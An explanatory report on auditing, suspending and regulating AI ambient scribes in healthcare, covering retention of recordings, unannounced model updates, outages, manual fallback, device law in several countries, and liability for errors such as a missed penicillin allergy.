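If a patient disputes a note, or an auditor wants to check it, the best evidence is the recording, but often it no longer exists. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for staff who handle patient data, allows hospitals to delete the recording and transcript once a health professional has signed off the summary as accurate. Accurx Scribe deletes the audio even earlier, as soon as it has transcribed the speech, according to *GP DPO Advice Note Accurx Scribe AI*, data protection advice for general practices. Without the audio, an auditor could still compare the note with any remaining transcript, but could not discover that the software had misheard a drug name.

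The recording is usually deleted once the clinician signs the note, because the signature is supposed to confirm that the note is right. Auditors need the recording to find out how far they can trust the signature, so deleting it at that point makes monitoring harder.

There are still good reasons to delete recordings. A recording contains much more than the note does, including the patient's voice, remarks by relatives and personal details that the doctor chose to leave out, and a leak can't be undone. Extra copies add to the risk. HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) reports that hospitals must give their suppliers clear instructions about any data the suppliers store.

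Keeping recordings could also make care worse. In Healthwatch England's poll, 48% of people were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% if they were talking about domestic abuse. One patient who found out about a scribe afterwards said they would have told the doctor less if they had known. People may hold back more if they expect a hospital to store their words for months, and an audit cannot find a symptom that the patient never mentioned. The duty not to harm patients therefore gives reasons both to delete recordings and to keep them.

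NHS England's guidance makes an exception to deletion for recordings that an organisation has a clear reason to keep, such as monitoring the tool's performance, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*. A hospital with 20,000 visits a month could keep a random sample of 1,140 recordings (5.7%), audit them within a few weeks and then delete them. It could delete the rest on the normal schedule.

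The design of such an audit would affect what it can show. If doctors know in advance which visits are in the sample, they may review those notes more carefully than usual. If patients can refuse, the sample will contain fewer sensitive conversations, and the hospital will know least about the notes from those visits.

A random sample is also little help with complaints. In the penicillin case, the allergic reaction happened six weeks after the visit. Even if the hospital still had its sample, the chance that it included the recording of that visit would be only 5.7%. Asking patients to check their notes before the hospital deletes the audio would catch some errors in time.

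### Unannounced model changes

Monitoring compares one period with another, so the hospital needs to know when the product changed. Vendors usually run the software on their own servers, so they can update it without the hospital installing anything. Joyce and colleagues warn that frequent updates can alter a tool's risks, and say that hospitals should require vendors to highlight any version change that could affect patient safety. It is not known how often vendors make such changes without notice.

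A rise in errors is harder to detect when auditors don't know the date the software changed. If an update doubles the serious error rate from 2% to 4% on the 21st of a 30-day month, the average for the month is only 2.7%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.7% would take about 8,000 audited notes per period, seven times as many as comparing the old and new versions directly. If every note carried a version number, auditors could group the notes by version instead of by month. If they later found an error, they could also find the other notes that the same version wrote and that might contain it.

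Without version numbers, a hospital can look for indirect signs that the scribe has changed, such as a sudden shift in the length or layout of drafts or in every clinician's edit rate. It can also run its old test recordings through the scribe every week, instead of waiting for the vendor to announce an update. Small differences would be weak evidence of a change, since drafts vary between runs anyway. But if the scribe had recorded an allergy in 20 consecutive runs and then missed it in the next three, staff would have good reason to call the vendor.

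### What health systems do

Joyce and colleagues based their paper on a workshop and interviews with people from health systems, AI companies and government. They found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI tools. At Duke, one of the more advanced examples, each AI tool has named owners, and dashboards track the number and severity of problems. Staff log complaints that fall short of a safety incident, such as a tool that is awkward to use, in a separate database. People at Duke wrote this description, and they don't report how many scribe errors the system has found or missed.

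*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI of all kinds. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but they agreed little on what to measure or when to act, and they had little evidence from systems in routine care. El Arab and colleagues caution that the reviews may share sources, so the agreement that monitoring is necessary may rest on fewer studies than it appears to.

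A hospital can test its own monitoring by adding 20 notes with known serious errors to the notes its auditors read, without telling the auditors, and counting how many they find. The test notes should be kept out of real patients' records. If the auditors find 8, the hospital should assume that its audits also miss more than half of the serious errors in ordinary notes.

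## When should clinicians go back to manual work, and what does that cost?

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on what it finds. When clinicians can no longer trust an AI scribe, they can go back to manual work for one note, one kind of visit or every visit. The table shows one workable arrangement.

| | One note | One kind of visit | The whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The clinician cannot vouch for the draft | The scribe does badly there, or nobody has tested it there | A serious error that reached a patient, an untested update or an outage |
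| Who decides | The clinician | The head of the clinic, with the hospital's safety lead | The safety lead, without waiting for a committee |
| What clinicians do | Check the draft in full or rewrite it | Write their own notes for those visits | Write all their own notes |
| Before AI notes resume | Nothing, unless the error recurs | A test on that kind of visit | A repair, a new test and a limited trial |

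### One note

A doctor should leave the draft unsigned if they cannot remember whether the patient has stopped a drug or only talked about stopping it, if an automated checker has flagged a missing fact, or if the recording broke off. In their review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, the gynaecologists Haimovich and Fazel (2026) propose excluding any AI output that staff cannot trace to its source.

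The doctor can then check every line against the recording, if it still exists, or discard the draft and write the note. Listening to a 15-minute visit takes about 15 minutes, so a doctor who remembers the visit well can usually rewrite the note faster. If a doctor writes 10 notes a day and spends an extra 15 minutes on one note in 50, this adds an average of 3 minutes a day.

Holding a note back is also risky, because the next clinician may find nothing in the record. So the doctor should enter any allergy, drug change or urgent plan by hand straight away and finish the rest later.

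If an error is found after the doctor signs the note, the doctor can add a dated correction and leave the original text visible, so that colleagues who acted on it can see what changed. Anyone who received a letter based on the note needs the correction too. In the penicillin case, the doctor would also have to add the reaction to the allergy list.

### One kind of visit

AI scribes work poorly for some visits. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, finds that Abridge misses emotional tone, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). Boyer says that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say. An accurate summary of their words could therefore leave out the most important finding.

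In other visits, the patient holds back. *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of a journal article, advises clinicians to offer to turn the scribe off for sensitive topics and chart those by hand.

Haimovich and Fazel would also exclude tasks that a hospital has not validated and patient groups missing from its local tests. If a hospital had never tested visits with interpreters, its clinicians would have to write those notes themselves until it had. This protects the patients from untested software, but their doctor may type through the visit and write the note in a hurry. To exclude these patients fairly, the hospital should therefore give them longer appointments and set a date for the missing test.

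Clinicians sometimes stop using an AI scribe without being told to. For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) interviewed 45 people about an NHS pilot in the English Midlands. Some primary care staff stopped using the scribe before the pilot ended, mostly because of inaccurate text, limited functions and templates that were hard to change. If nobody asks them why they stopped, their colleagues may go on signing notes with the same faults.

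Barring the scribe from one type of visit is also a reason to check earlier notes from those visits. If a clinic stops using it for telephone visits because it records examinations that never happened, some earlier telephone notes probably contain the same error. Those notes are fairly easy to find, because software can list every telephone note that includes physical findings.

### When to suspend the whole service

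Haimovich and Fazel recommend that hospitals decide in advance what would make them pause an AI tool, such as a serious error attributable to the system, an error rate above a set threshold, or a product update that nobody has validated. They acknowledge that the evidence they reviewed included no evaluation of whether their proposed measures reduce harm.

Their first trigger needs to be narrower for a scribe. At the Davis pilot's rate of 5.3%, a hospital producing 5,000 drafts a day would have about 265 with a potentially serious error. A rule to suspend the scribe after any serious error would shut it down on the first day. A more practical rule would suspend it when a serious error affected a patient's care after the note was signed, or when the same serious error appeared in several notes.

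A threshold can also lead a hospital to suspend a scribe needlessly, because small audits give false alarms. In the earlier example of 50 audited notes a month, a limit of two notes with a serious error would trigger a suspension in about a quarter of months even if the scribe's error rate had not changed. The hospital could instead treat the limit as a signal to audit several hundred more notes within days, and suspend the scribe if those confirmed the rise.

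An unvalidated update is the simplest trigger for returning to manual notes because nobody has to count errors, but the hospital has to know about the update. Pausing the scribe for every update would create a lot of manual work. There would be less if the vendor left the old version running until the hospital had tested the new one.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop the service quickly. NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, who would be a natural choice. If the decision had to wait five working days for a committee, the hospital in the example would produce another 25,000 notes.

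No hospital appears to have published an account of suspending an AI scribe because its notes were wrong, although vendors do publish notices about outages. NHS England has told health care providers to stop using scribes that do not meet national standards, according to Tech Monitor, but it did so because of poor compliance with rules on data protection and clinical safety, not because of a measured rise in errors.

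### Outages, and failures that nobody notices

Hospitals already plan for the loss of their whole record system. The established US model is ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide from the federal office for health information technology. ONC recommends a written policy for downtime, meaning any period when staff cannot use the system. The policy should cover:

- when to declare a downtime, and how to tell everyone
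- who takes charge on the clinical side and on the technical side
- how staff will enter the information they collected in the meantime.

Each patient care area should have enough paper forms for at least eight hours, and staff should have an unannounced drill at least once a year. The hospital also needs a way to reach staff without relying on the failed system, such as a chain of mobile phone calls.

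Most of this also applies to a scribe, but returning to manual work is easier because clinicians can usually still read the record and type into it. Accurx Scribe was unavailable for 95 minutes on the morning of Monday, April 27, 2026. Accurx (2026) explains that a change at its supplier, Tandem Health, had increased the memory a database needed for each request, and the Monday rush then used up the remaining memory. Clinicians who opened the scribe saw an error message and went back to typing. According to Accurx, the product is live in more than half of general practices, so a fault at one supplier can force a large part of a country's primary care to return to manual notes at once.

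The outage took up 0.22% of April, which matches the 99.78% uptime that Accurx reported for the month. NHS England gives 99.9% as an example of a target, which would allow about 43 minutes of downtime in April. These percentages include nights and weekends. For a practice open 200 hours a month, a 95-minute outage on a Monday morning takes up 0.8% of its working time.

Clinicians already in a consultation had more trouble working out what was wrong. The screen showed a warning about a slow internet connection while the scribe kept recording. Accurx says they would still have received a note if they kept the browser tab open until the service returned, but elsewhere in its report it says the scribe would not have transcribed consultations in progress.

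An AI scribe can fail while appearing to work, which makes the failure harder to notice than a record system outage. On November 21, 2025, an unexpected restart at Healthie, a health software company, stopped transcription mid-visit and left partial transcripts, according to Pingoru's *Interruption in Transcribing for Instant Transcribes and AI Scribes* (2025), a copy of the company's status notice. A language model can presumably write a fluent note from half a conversation. If transcription had stopped halfway through the visit in the penicillin case, the note would have omitted the patient's reaction, which she mentioned near the end.

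Three months later, a small percentage of Healthie's scribe sessions produced no note, and the problem took ten days to resolve (Pingoru's *AI Scribe*, 2026). A bad model update could be even harder to notice, because every session would run normally and produce a note that looked complete.

ONC recommends an in-depth review of any unexpected downtime that lasts more than 24 hours, but that limit makes little sense for a scribe. The Accurx outage was far too short to qualify, as was an eight-hour disruption at the scribe company Heidi Health in March 2025 (IsDown, *Processing Delays*, 2025). A bad update wouldn't qualify either, because it involves no downtime. The number of notes affected would be a better trigger for a review than the number of hours offline.

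Some silent failures are easy to catch. Software could compare the length of the transcript with the length of the visit and block signing if, for example, the transcript covered only 9 minutes of a 20-minute visit. This check would not catch a model that has the whole transcript but leaves an allergy out of the note.

### Finding and correcting old notes

Suspending a scribe protects only future patients. The faulty notes it has already written stay in the record until somebody finds them.

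Suppose a bad update ran for ten working days before the hospital with 5,000 notes a day noticed. Rereading all 50,000 suspect notes at ten minutes each would take more than 8,300 hours, so the hospital would have to narrow the search, starting with the software version. Haimovich and Fazel recommend recording the product version with every AI-related error, and the notes themselves need version numbers too. These records can matter long afterwards, and *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026), by the British law firm Weightmans, advises health care providers to consider whether they could reconstruct an AI tool's role in a patient's care months or even years later.

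The next step depends on the type of error. Staff can search the notes for a known fabrication, such as a standard phrase that the update started to insert. If an allergy is missing from the notes, they can instead search the transcripts for words such as "allergic", "penicillin" and "swelling", and compare the results with the notes. If the search reduced the 50,000 notes to 2,000, checking those would take about 333 hours. Staff could start with patients who have appointments or new prescriptions in the next few days.

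Transcripts may be deleted before anyone notices a fault. When some Accurx notes failed to save to patients' records in November 2025, the company told users that the transcript and summary would remain available for 30 days, according to IsDown (2025). The woman in the penicillin case had her reaction after six weeks. If that had been the hospital's first sign of a fault, a 30-day limit would have removed the transcripts of her visit and every earlier one. The hospital would then have to write to the affected patients asking them to check their allergies, medicines and plans.

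Besides correcting the notes, staff have to check referral letters, billing codes and later notes, which may already contain the errors. The hospital could use a list of everyone who received a document based on a faulty note to decide whom to contact, but staff would still have to trace text that clinicians copied.

### What to show before restarting

After a simple outage, the hospital mainly needs to confirm that the service is stable and that every visit during the outage has a note. IsDown (2025) reports that in February 2025 a model provider's failure stopped Heidi Health from generating notes, although recording still worked, and users had to generate the missing notes afterwards. Someone has to check the appointment list against the medical record, or a visit could be left without a note.

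After a suspension for errors, a vendor's assurance that it has fixed the fault is not enough. A reasonable standard would have four parts:

1. The vendor explains what caused the error, or goes back to the version the hospital had tested before.
2. The hospital reruns its old test recordings, to check that the repair has not made something else worse.
3. It runs new tests aimed at the fault. If the scribe was dropping allergies, staff could write 60 different scripts in which a patient mentions one. If all 60 notes include the allergy, the rule of three puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 5%.
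4. A few clinicians use the scribe for several days and check every note in full before everyone else returns.

The person who approves the restart should not be under pressure to recover the lost hours. It would help to write down the restart standard before any suspension, since people may lower it once clinicians are working late.

### The hours at stake

The best estimate of the time scribes save comes from *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, the study of 8,581 clinicians mentioned earlier. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians at five US academic institutions who received a scribe with colleagues who did not. Those with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours with patients (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3).

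For 500 clinicians who each have eight scheduled hours a day, the time to find again during a suspension is

500 × 16 / 60 ≈ 133 hours a day

With the confidence interval, the range is 114 to 153 hours. A 95-minute outage would cost the same group about 26 hours.

Savings varied widely between users. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, so a hospital with 500 of them would need about 228 more hours a day without it. The study was not a randomised trial, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so the savings might be smaller for those who did not want one. A sudden return to typing could also add more time than the study's average saving, because clinicians would have no time to adjust.

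How disruptive a suspension is depends on how the hospital has used the saved time. If clinicians have kept it free, they can use it to write notes. If the hospital had filled all 133 hours with half-hour appointments, it would have to cancel about 267 appointments a day or ask staff to work late. The institutions in the study were far from this, with only 0.49 extra visits per clinician per week, and none required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients. Haimovich and Fazel warn against automatically turning saved time into appointments before its effect on workload and safety is clear. Keeping some of that time free also makes it easier to suspend a faulty scribe.

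### Whether the manual notes would be better

Suspending AI-written notes reduces harm only if the notes clinicians write instead contain fewer serious errors. Suppose a bad update has raised the share of signed notes with a serious error to 4%, or 200 of the hospital's 5,000 notes a day. A day of suspension would take 133 hours of clinicians' time, and the table shows what it would achieve.

| Handwritten notes with a serious error | Faulty notes avoided per day | Clinicians' time per faulty note avoided |
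|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 80 minutes |
| 3% | 50 | 160 minutes |
| 4% | 0 | No benefit |

Nobody has measured the true error rate in handwritten notes on the same scale, so a hospital cannot yet make this calculation with real numbers. That rate probably also rises during a suspension, when clinicians write more notes with no extra time. If a fault affects only one kind of visit, suspending the tool for just those visits could avoid nearly as many errors with much less manual work.

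A doctor who trusts a scribe may take no notes during the visit, discover in the evening that the draft is missing, and have to write the note late. According to Accurx's risk assessment of its own outage, a clinician who relies on the scribe this way in a complex consultation could leave important details out of the record. Clear error messages lower the risk, but only for failures that produce one.

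A doctor in this position may struggle to remember the visit. A few of the clinicians interviewed by Cresswell and colleagues said that reading AI summaries, unlike reading their own notes, did not remind them of the consultation. Brief jottings made during the visit, suggested earlier as an aid to sign-off review, would also give the doctor something to work from. Clinicians who write a note later from memory should say so in the note, so that readers treat its details with more caution.

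Manual fallback depends on clinicians still being able to write a good note quickly. The general practitioners in the Midlands pilot could, because most had developed strong note-taking skills over years of brief consultations, but doctors who train with an AI scribe may not be able to. ONC warns that many health care organisations probably already have employees who do not know how to work with paper records.

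There is little direct evidence on whether AI scribes weaken clinicians' note-writing skills. Rotenstein and colleagues say the effect on residents' learning is unknown, and only 37 of the clinicians who received a scribe in their study were residents. Only about a third of all clinicians who received one used it in at least half of their visits, so many of the others presumably still wrote many notes themselves. Any loss of skill would probably show up later, among heavier users.

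Doctors who stop composing notes might also lose a chance to notice that the facts don't fit the diagnosis. One hospital clinician told Cresswell and colleagues that "the process of dictating a letter is the process of thinking about the facts". That is one person's account, however, and other clinicians in the pilot thought that explaining their reasoning aloud for the scribe made it clearer.

Hospitals could borrow ONC's idea of regular drills and have every clinician write notes by hand for one day a month. For 500 clinicians, this would add about 133 hours of work a month, or roughly 5% of the time that the scribe saves. If auditors checked some of those notes against recordings, the hospital would also learn how often its clinicians' own notes contain serious errors, which it needs to know to decide whether suspending the scribe is worthwhile.

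## Who is required to test, monitor and answer for missed errors?

The health organisation that uses an AI scribe is responsible for most of the work of testing, monitoring and suspending it. The vendor also has duties, and the clinician who signs a note is responsible for its contents. The extent of the vendor's legal duties depends largely on whether the scribe is classed as a medical device. In Britain, a scribe that drafts text for a clinician to review is usually not classed as one.

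### How England divides the duties

NHS England applies two safety standards to digital products in the NHS, whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 covers the supplier, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the product. The deploying organisation has to produce a hazard log, a safety case and a monitoring plan.

A hazard log lists the ways the product could hurt a patient, with the likely causes, the severity and the precautions. One entry for a scribe might be "omits a drug allergy", with the precaution that doctors type allergies into the allergy list themselves. In the safety case, the organisation then argues, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The earlier argument for using a scribe that makes mistakes depends on the same claim, but here the organisation has to write it down and defend it.

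A hospital can underestimate the remaining risk in its safety case if it lists "the clinician reviews every note" as the precaution against most hazards and assumes that review catches nearly everything. The hospital needs to estimate how many errors its clinicians miss, which is one reason NHS England wants it to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any of them, so being listed is not evidence that a scribe writes accurate notes. Pilots can last up to four months and have to meet the same standards as any other project.

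In July 2026, NHS England and the medicines and devices regulator told hospital leaders in a joint letter that contracts should give organisations the right to monitor performance and manage changes, including when the vendor updates the AI model (NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026). A hospital with such a contract would be less likely to find out about an update only when its notes suddenly changed.

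| | Vendor | Health organisation | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assesses the product's safety and supplies evidence on errors | Writes the safety case and hazard log, and checks whether the product is a device | Uses only products the organisation has approved |
| In routine use | Reports on performance, and has a legal duty of surveillance if the product is a device | Audits notes, collects its own data and handles incident reports | Reviews and approves every output |
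| After an injury | May owe compensation, depending largely on the contract | May be liable to the patient | Is professionally responsible for the note |

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on July 29, explains which scribes fall under device law. This depends on the product's intended purpose, which the MHRA infers from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. A product is a device if it is intended for diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, but not if it only documents a consultation, even though clinicians will rely on the document.

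MHRA gives nine examples, and these six show roughly where the line falls:

| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a visit for the clinician to review | No |
| Does exactly the same, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud, for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the conversation and the patient's record, for the clinician to review | No |
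| Summarises a visit and offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them | Yes |

In all five of MHRA's examples of products that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output. But a product that suggests diagnoses is a device even if a clinician reviews every suggestion.

It is less clear whether a scribe that only wrote summaries, but saved them without review, would count as a device. The only example that skips review also orders tests, which would probably make it a device anyway. NHS England requires users to approve outputs before anyone acts on them, so it would not allow organisations to use a scribe that skips review, whether or not it counts as a device.

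The British test also depends on the review that the manufacturer intends, so a scribe apparently remains an administrative tool even if most of the doctors who use it sign notes without reading them. An error does not turn it into a medical device either, because MHRA does not treat unintended outputs as a new purpose in themselves. The unplanned instruction to take aspirin in the Davis pilot would therefore be a malfunction in a documentation tool, although it would look like medical advice to the patient.

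The MHRA expects manufacturers to deal with known hazards such as hallucination through design or other protective measures before they resort to warnings, which it calls "the lowest level of risk reduction". By that standard, a banner telling doctors to check the note is a weak precaution. But the guidance leaves others to ensure the safe use of products that are not medical devices, so hospitals that want better design in those products have to demand it when they buy.

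### What the earlier rule required

The guidance reversed what NHS England had told hospitals. In June 2025, NHS England said that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class 1 device status, according to SSLMCs, a body that represents family doctors. Its guidance still gave the same reasoning in April 2026. A tool that produces a plain transcript was probably not a device because the transcript is easy to verify, but one that produces a summary probably was because generative AI processes the text further.

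The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that the change weakens oversight and moves responsibility onto clinicians and hospitals. The college points out that a scribe must judge what is important enough to include, and that its choices can affect later decisions. It also objects that two similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently, and MHRA's own examples confirm this.

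The penicillin case supports the college's first point. The scribe made no recommendation, but its omission of the allergy influenced what the urgent care clinician prescribed. MHRA can reply that any record influences later care, and that device regulation would be unworkable if it covered everything clinicians read, which is a fair reason for having a boundary. But MHRA bases its boundary on the software's purpose rather than the danger of its errors, so device law does not cover omissions from an ordinary summary, however harmful they are.

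The old rule probably protected patients less than the college's criticism suggests. Manufacturers declare their own products Class I, and only products in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body, so registration never showed that an independent tester had checked a scribe's notes. The more serious loss is the legal duty of medical device makers to monitor their products after sale. Without that duty, a hospital has to secure the vendor's error data through its contract, and a small general practice may have little power to negotiate such a contract.

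### The National Commission's plans

The rules may change again. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that MHRA set up in 2025, gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported on September 10, 2026. It recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices, stronger enforcement powers, and a public search tool for safety incidents. New AI models would start out under close supervision, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

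The Commission also wants vendors, health organisations, clinicians and regulators to share responsibility. Contracts between manufacturers and health care providers would specify who takes which precautions, so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight" after deployment. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission criticised self-declared Class I status because it leaves regulators with a limited understanding of many products' risks and benefits. The Commission also found that some products may need more oversight before use.

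The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, but most of the work is still to be done. MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on device definitions by spring 2027, according to *AI In Healthcare* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. Changes to the law would follow the consultation.

Several of the strongest recommendations, including continuous monitoring, apply to medical devices, so they will not cover a scribe that only drafts notes unless the definition of a medical device changes. The Commission also proposes regulating the specific medical functions within a multi-purpose product, as techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* explains. techUK, which represents technology companies, welcomes this idea. Under such a system, regulators could closely examine a feature that suggests diagnoses but not check the note-drafting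 feature at all, even if it leaves out allergies. Clearer contracts and shared responsibility could help with ordinary scribes sooner, because they don't depend on a new definition.

### Australia, the United States and the European Union

To find out what AI scribes on the market do, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) sent a voluntary survey to about 100 suppliers, received 40 responses, and then examined the 12 most widely used products. According to Information Age, eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two needed further investigation and two were unlikely to be devices.

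The TGA found that these eight scribes did more than write notes, for example by suggesting diagnoses or treatments, but it did not find that their notes were worse. Some suppliers may never have considered whether device law applied to them. The TGA's criteria are similar to the MHRA's, so a scribe with the same functions would probably be a device in Britain too. A hospital should therefore check what its product does now, since the vendor may have added functions since purchase.

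In Australia, some AI scribes that support clinical decisions can be exempt from registration. To qualify, they must not analyse information from another medical device and must show how they arrived at a recommendation. They are still medical devices and must comply with the other rules for devices. The exemption relies on clinicians being able to judge the reasoning they see, which is plausible for a suggested diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning does not help them notice an omission, such as a missing allergy, because the scribe gives no reasoning for what it leaves out.

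In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of health software from medical device law. It excludes administrative software and, under certain conditions, software for electronic patient records. One condition is that health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. Another is that the software is not intended to interpret or analyse the records for diagnosis or treatment. The Act also excludes some software that makes recommendations, if professionals can independently review the basis for them and need not rely primarily on the software. Vendors therefore generally do not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a scribe that only drafts notes.

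Federal rules on health IT may also loosen. Developers of certified record systems must tell users how certain predictive tools were built and tested, in disclosures often called model cards. In December 2025, ONC, the federal health IT office, proposed dropping this requirement. Many scribes may never have needed these disclosures, which concern decision support, but hospitals could get less information about a scribe that also makes recommendations.

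Some US states have written clinician review into law. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes only if they review the AI-created records according to the state medical board's standards. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters, but waives it if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. Biro's experiment with such messages suggests that providers can miss errors in the replies they review, so some patients could receive faulty replies with no disclaimer.

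European Union law also bases device status on intended purpose, but it is stricter than British law about software that qualifies. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in Class IIa or higher, so it needs outside certification. EU device rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a vendor selling the same scribe in Belfast and Liverpool has to consider both sets of rules.

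### The "drafting fiction"

Rules in many countries treat the AI's text as a draft until a clinician approves it. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) calls this a legal fiction, meaning a convention that helps to assign responsibility, and does not accuse anyone of deceit. Atiku analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of which dealt directly with AI scribes.

The convention that clinicians review AI-written notes serves several purposes. A leaflet from the Royal Devon hospitals reassures patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". Ontario's privacy commissioner wants review to be a rule for organisations' records, with systems that mark unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure. Australian guidance makes clinicians responsible for the note by requiring them to confirm that it is "true, accurate, and complete".

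Atiku objects that official bodies rely on manual review while saying little about how to make it work. Their documents include warnings that scribes can invent diagnoses, leave out treatment steps and confuse "does" with "does not", and some also mention automation bias. But few specify how many minutes a clinician should have for each note, whether to check it against memory, the transcript or the recording, or when a draft is too doubtful to use. One English test found errors in summaries from every product it covered, and also found that accuracy changed over time as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned one version's typical mistakes may therefore look for the wrong ones after an update.

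As a result, Atiku argues, clinicians answer for risks that vendors and employers helped to create. Atiku proposes defining a reasonable standard of checking, protecting time for it, and funding manual note-taking for patients who refuse an AI scribe. Atiku also suggests that hospitals pause or restrict a scribe if one group of patients has a much higher rate of corrections or missed negatives than others.

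The study is limited because only Atiku coded the documents, and official documents cannot show how clinicians work. A hospital might protect review time even though no regulator requires it to. The study therefore establishes only a gap in the rules, but the experiments on review described earlier give good reason to take that gap seriously.

For a busy doctor, even one extra minute per note could cancel the average time saving from an AI scribe. This may explain why official bodies avoid setting protected time for review.

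### The clinician was in the room

A good reply to Atiku's argument is that the clinician heard the conversation, saw the rash, examined the knee and knows the plan. A vendor has none of this information, and an auditor with a recording has only part of it. Clinicians have also always answered for letters that other people typed. If nobody in particular had to approve a note, errors would probably be more common, and patients would find it harder to get them corrected.

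This reply justifies requiring clinicians to review notes, and Atiku accepts that documentation remains clinical work. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a complaint from doctors and patient advocates that the MHRA relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess. The reply partly answers this complaint, because a doctor can notice that a note records the wrong knee without understanding language models.

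But a doctor who can judge one note may still know little about the product. If a doctor notices that a note omits an allergy, they cannot tell whether the error is rare or the tenth that week across the hospital. The vendor knows when it changed the model, and the hospital decides how long appointments last and whether to keep recordings for audits. Having been in the room also helps the doctor less if they sign the note that evening, after 19 other visits.

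A fairer approach would divide responsibility according to what each party can control. Clinicians would answer for errors that a careful reader with adequate time should notice. Hospitals would answer for failing to provide that time or for ignoring a pattern of errors, and vendors for foreseeable faults and changes they did not disclose. The Commission's plan for shared responsibility points in this direction but does not yet give patients or doctors a rule to rely on.

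### Who pays when a missed error injures someone

NHS England describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law. Its guidance says that an NHS trust or general practice has a duty of care to its patients that it cannot delegate. The trust or practice may have to pay a claim if no other party is clearly liable or if the vendor lacks enough insurance. It can then try to recover the money from the vendor, so the terms of their contract are important. Customising the scribe could complicate this. If a hospital writes its own note template and leaves out a place for allergies, the vendor can blame the hospital for the omission.

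Clinicians also have professional duties. According to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, they are responsible for the information a scribe collects on their behalf. A professional regulator could therefore investigate a doctor for signing notes without reading them, even if the employer paid the compensation.

According to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group who answered the National Commission's call for evidence said the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. These people chose to respond, so they may have been more worried than most. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, was preparing a statement on liability for harm from AI. It had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient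 cannot sue the AI scribe itself.

No court appears to have issued a reported judgment on an injury caused by an AI scribe's error, and there seem to be no published figures on such malpractice claims. This may be only because such cases are new, settle privately or go unrecognised. A fairly close American example is a proposed class action that a patient filed against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025. The patient alleges that Sharp recorded visits with Abridge without consent, and that the resulting note falsely said the patient had agreed to the recording. If true, the note contained a fabrication, but the claim is about privacy rather than an injury from wrong treatment.

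The penicillin case shows why an injured patient might struggle to win an ordinary negligence claim. The woman would have to prove that she told her doctor about the reaction, that a careful doctor would have recorded it, and that the omission led to her injury. The signed note does not record an allergy, so it supports a doctor who does not remember the remark, and her doctor's clinic has probably deleted the recording by the time she falls ill. The urgent care clinic could share the blame if its prescriber failed to ask about allergies.

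If she won, her doctor's practice might try to recover some of the money from the vendor. It would need the AI's original draft to show that the scribe had left out the allergy and that the doctor had not deleted it while editing. The draft would also show that the doctor could have added the allergy but signed the note without it.
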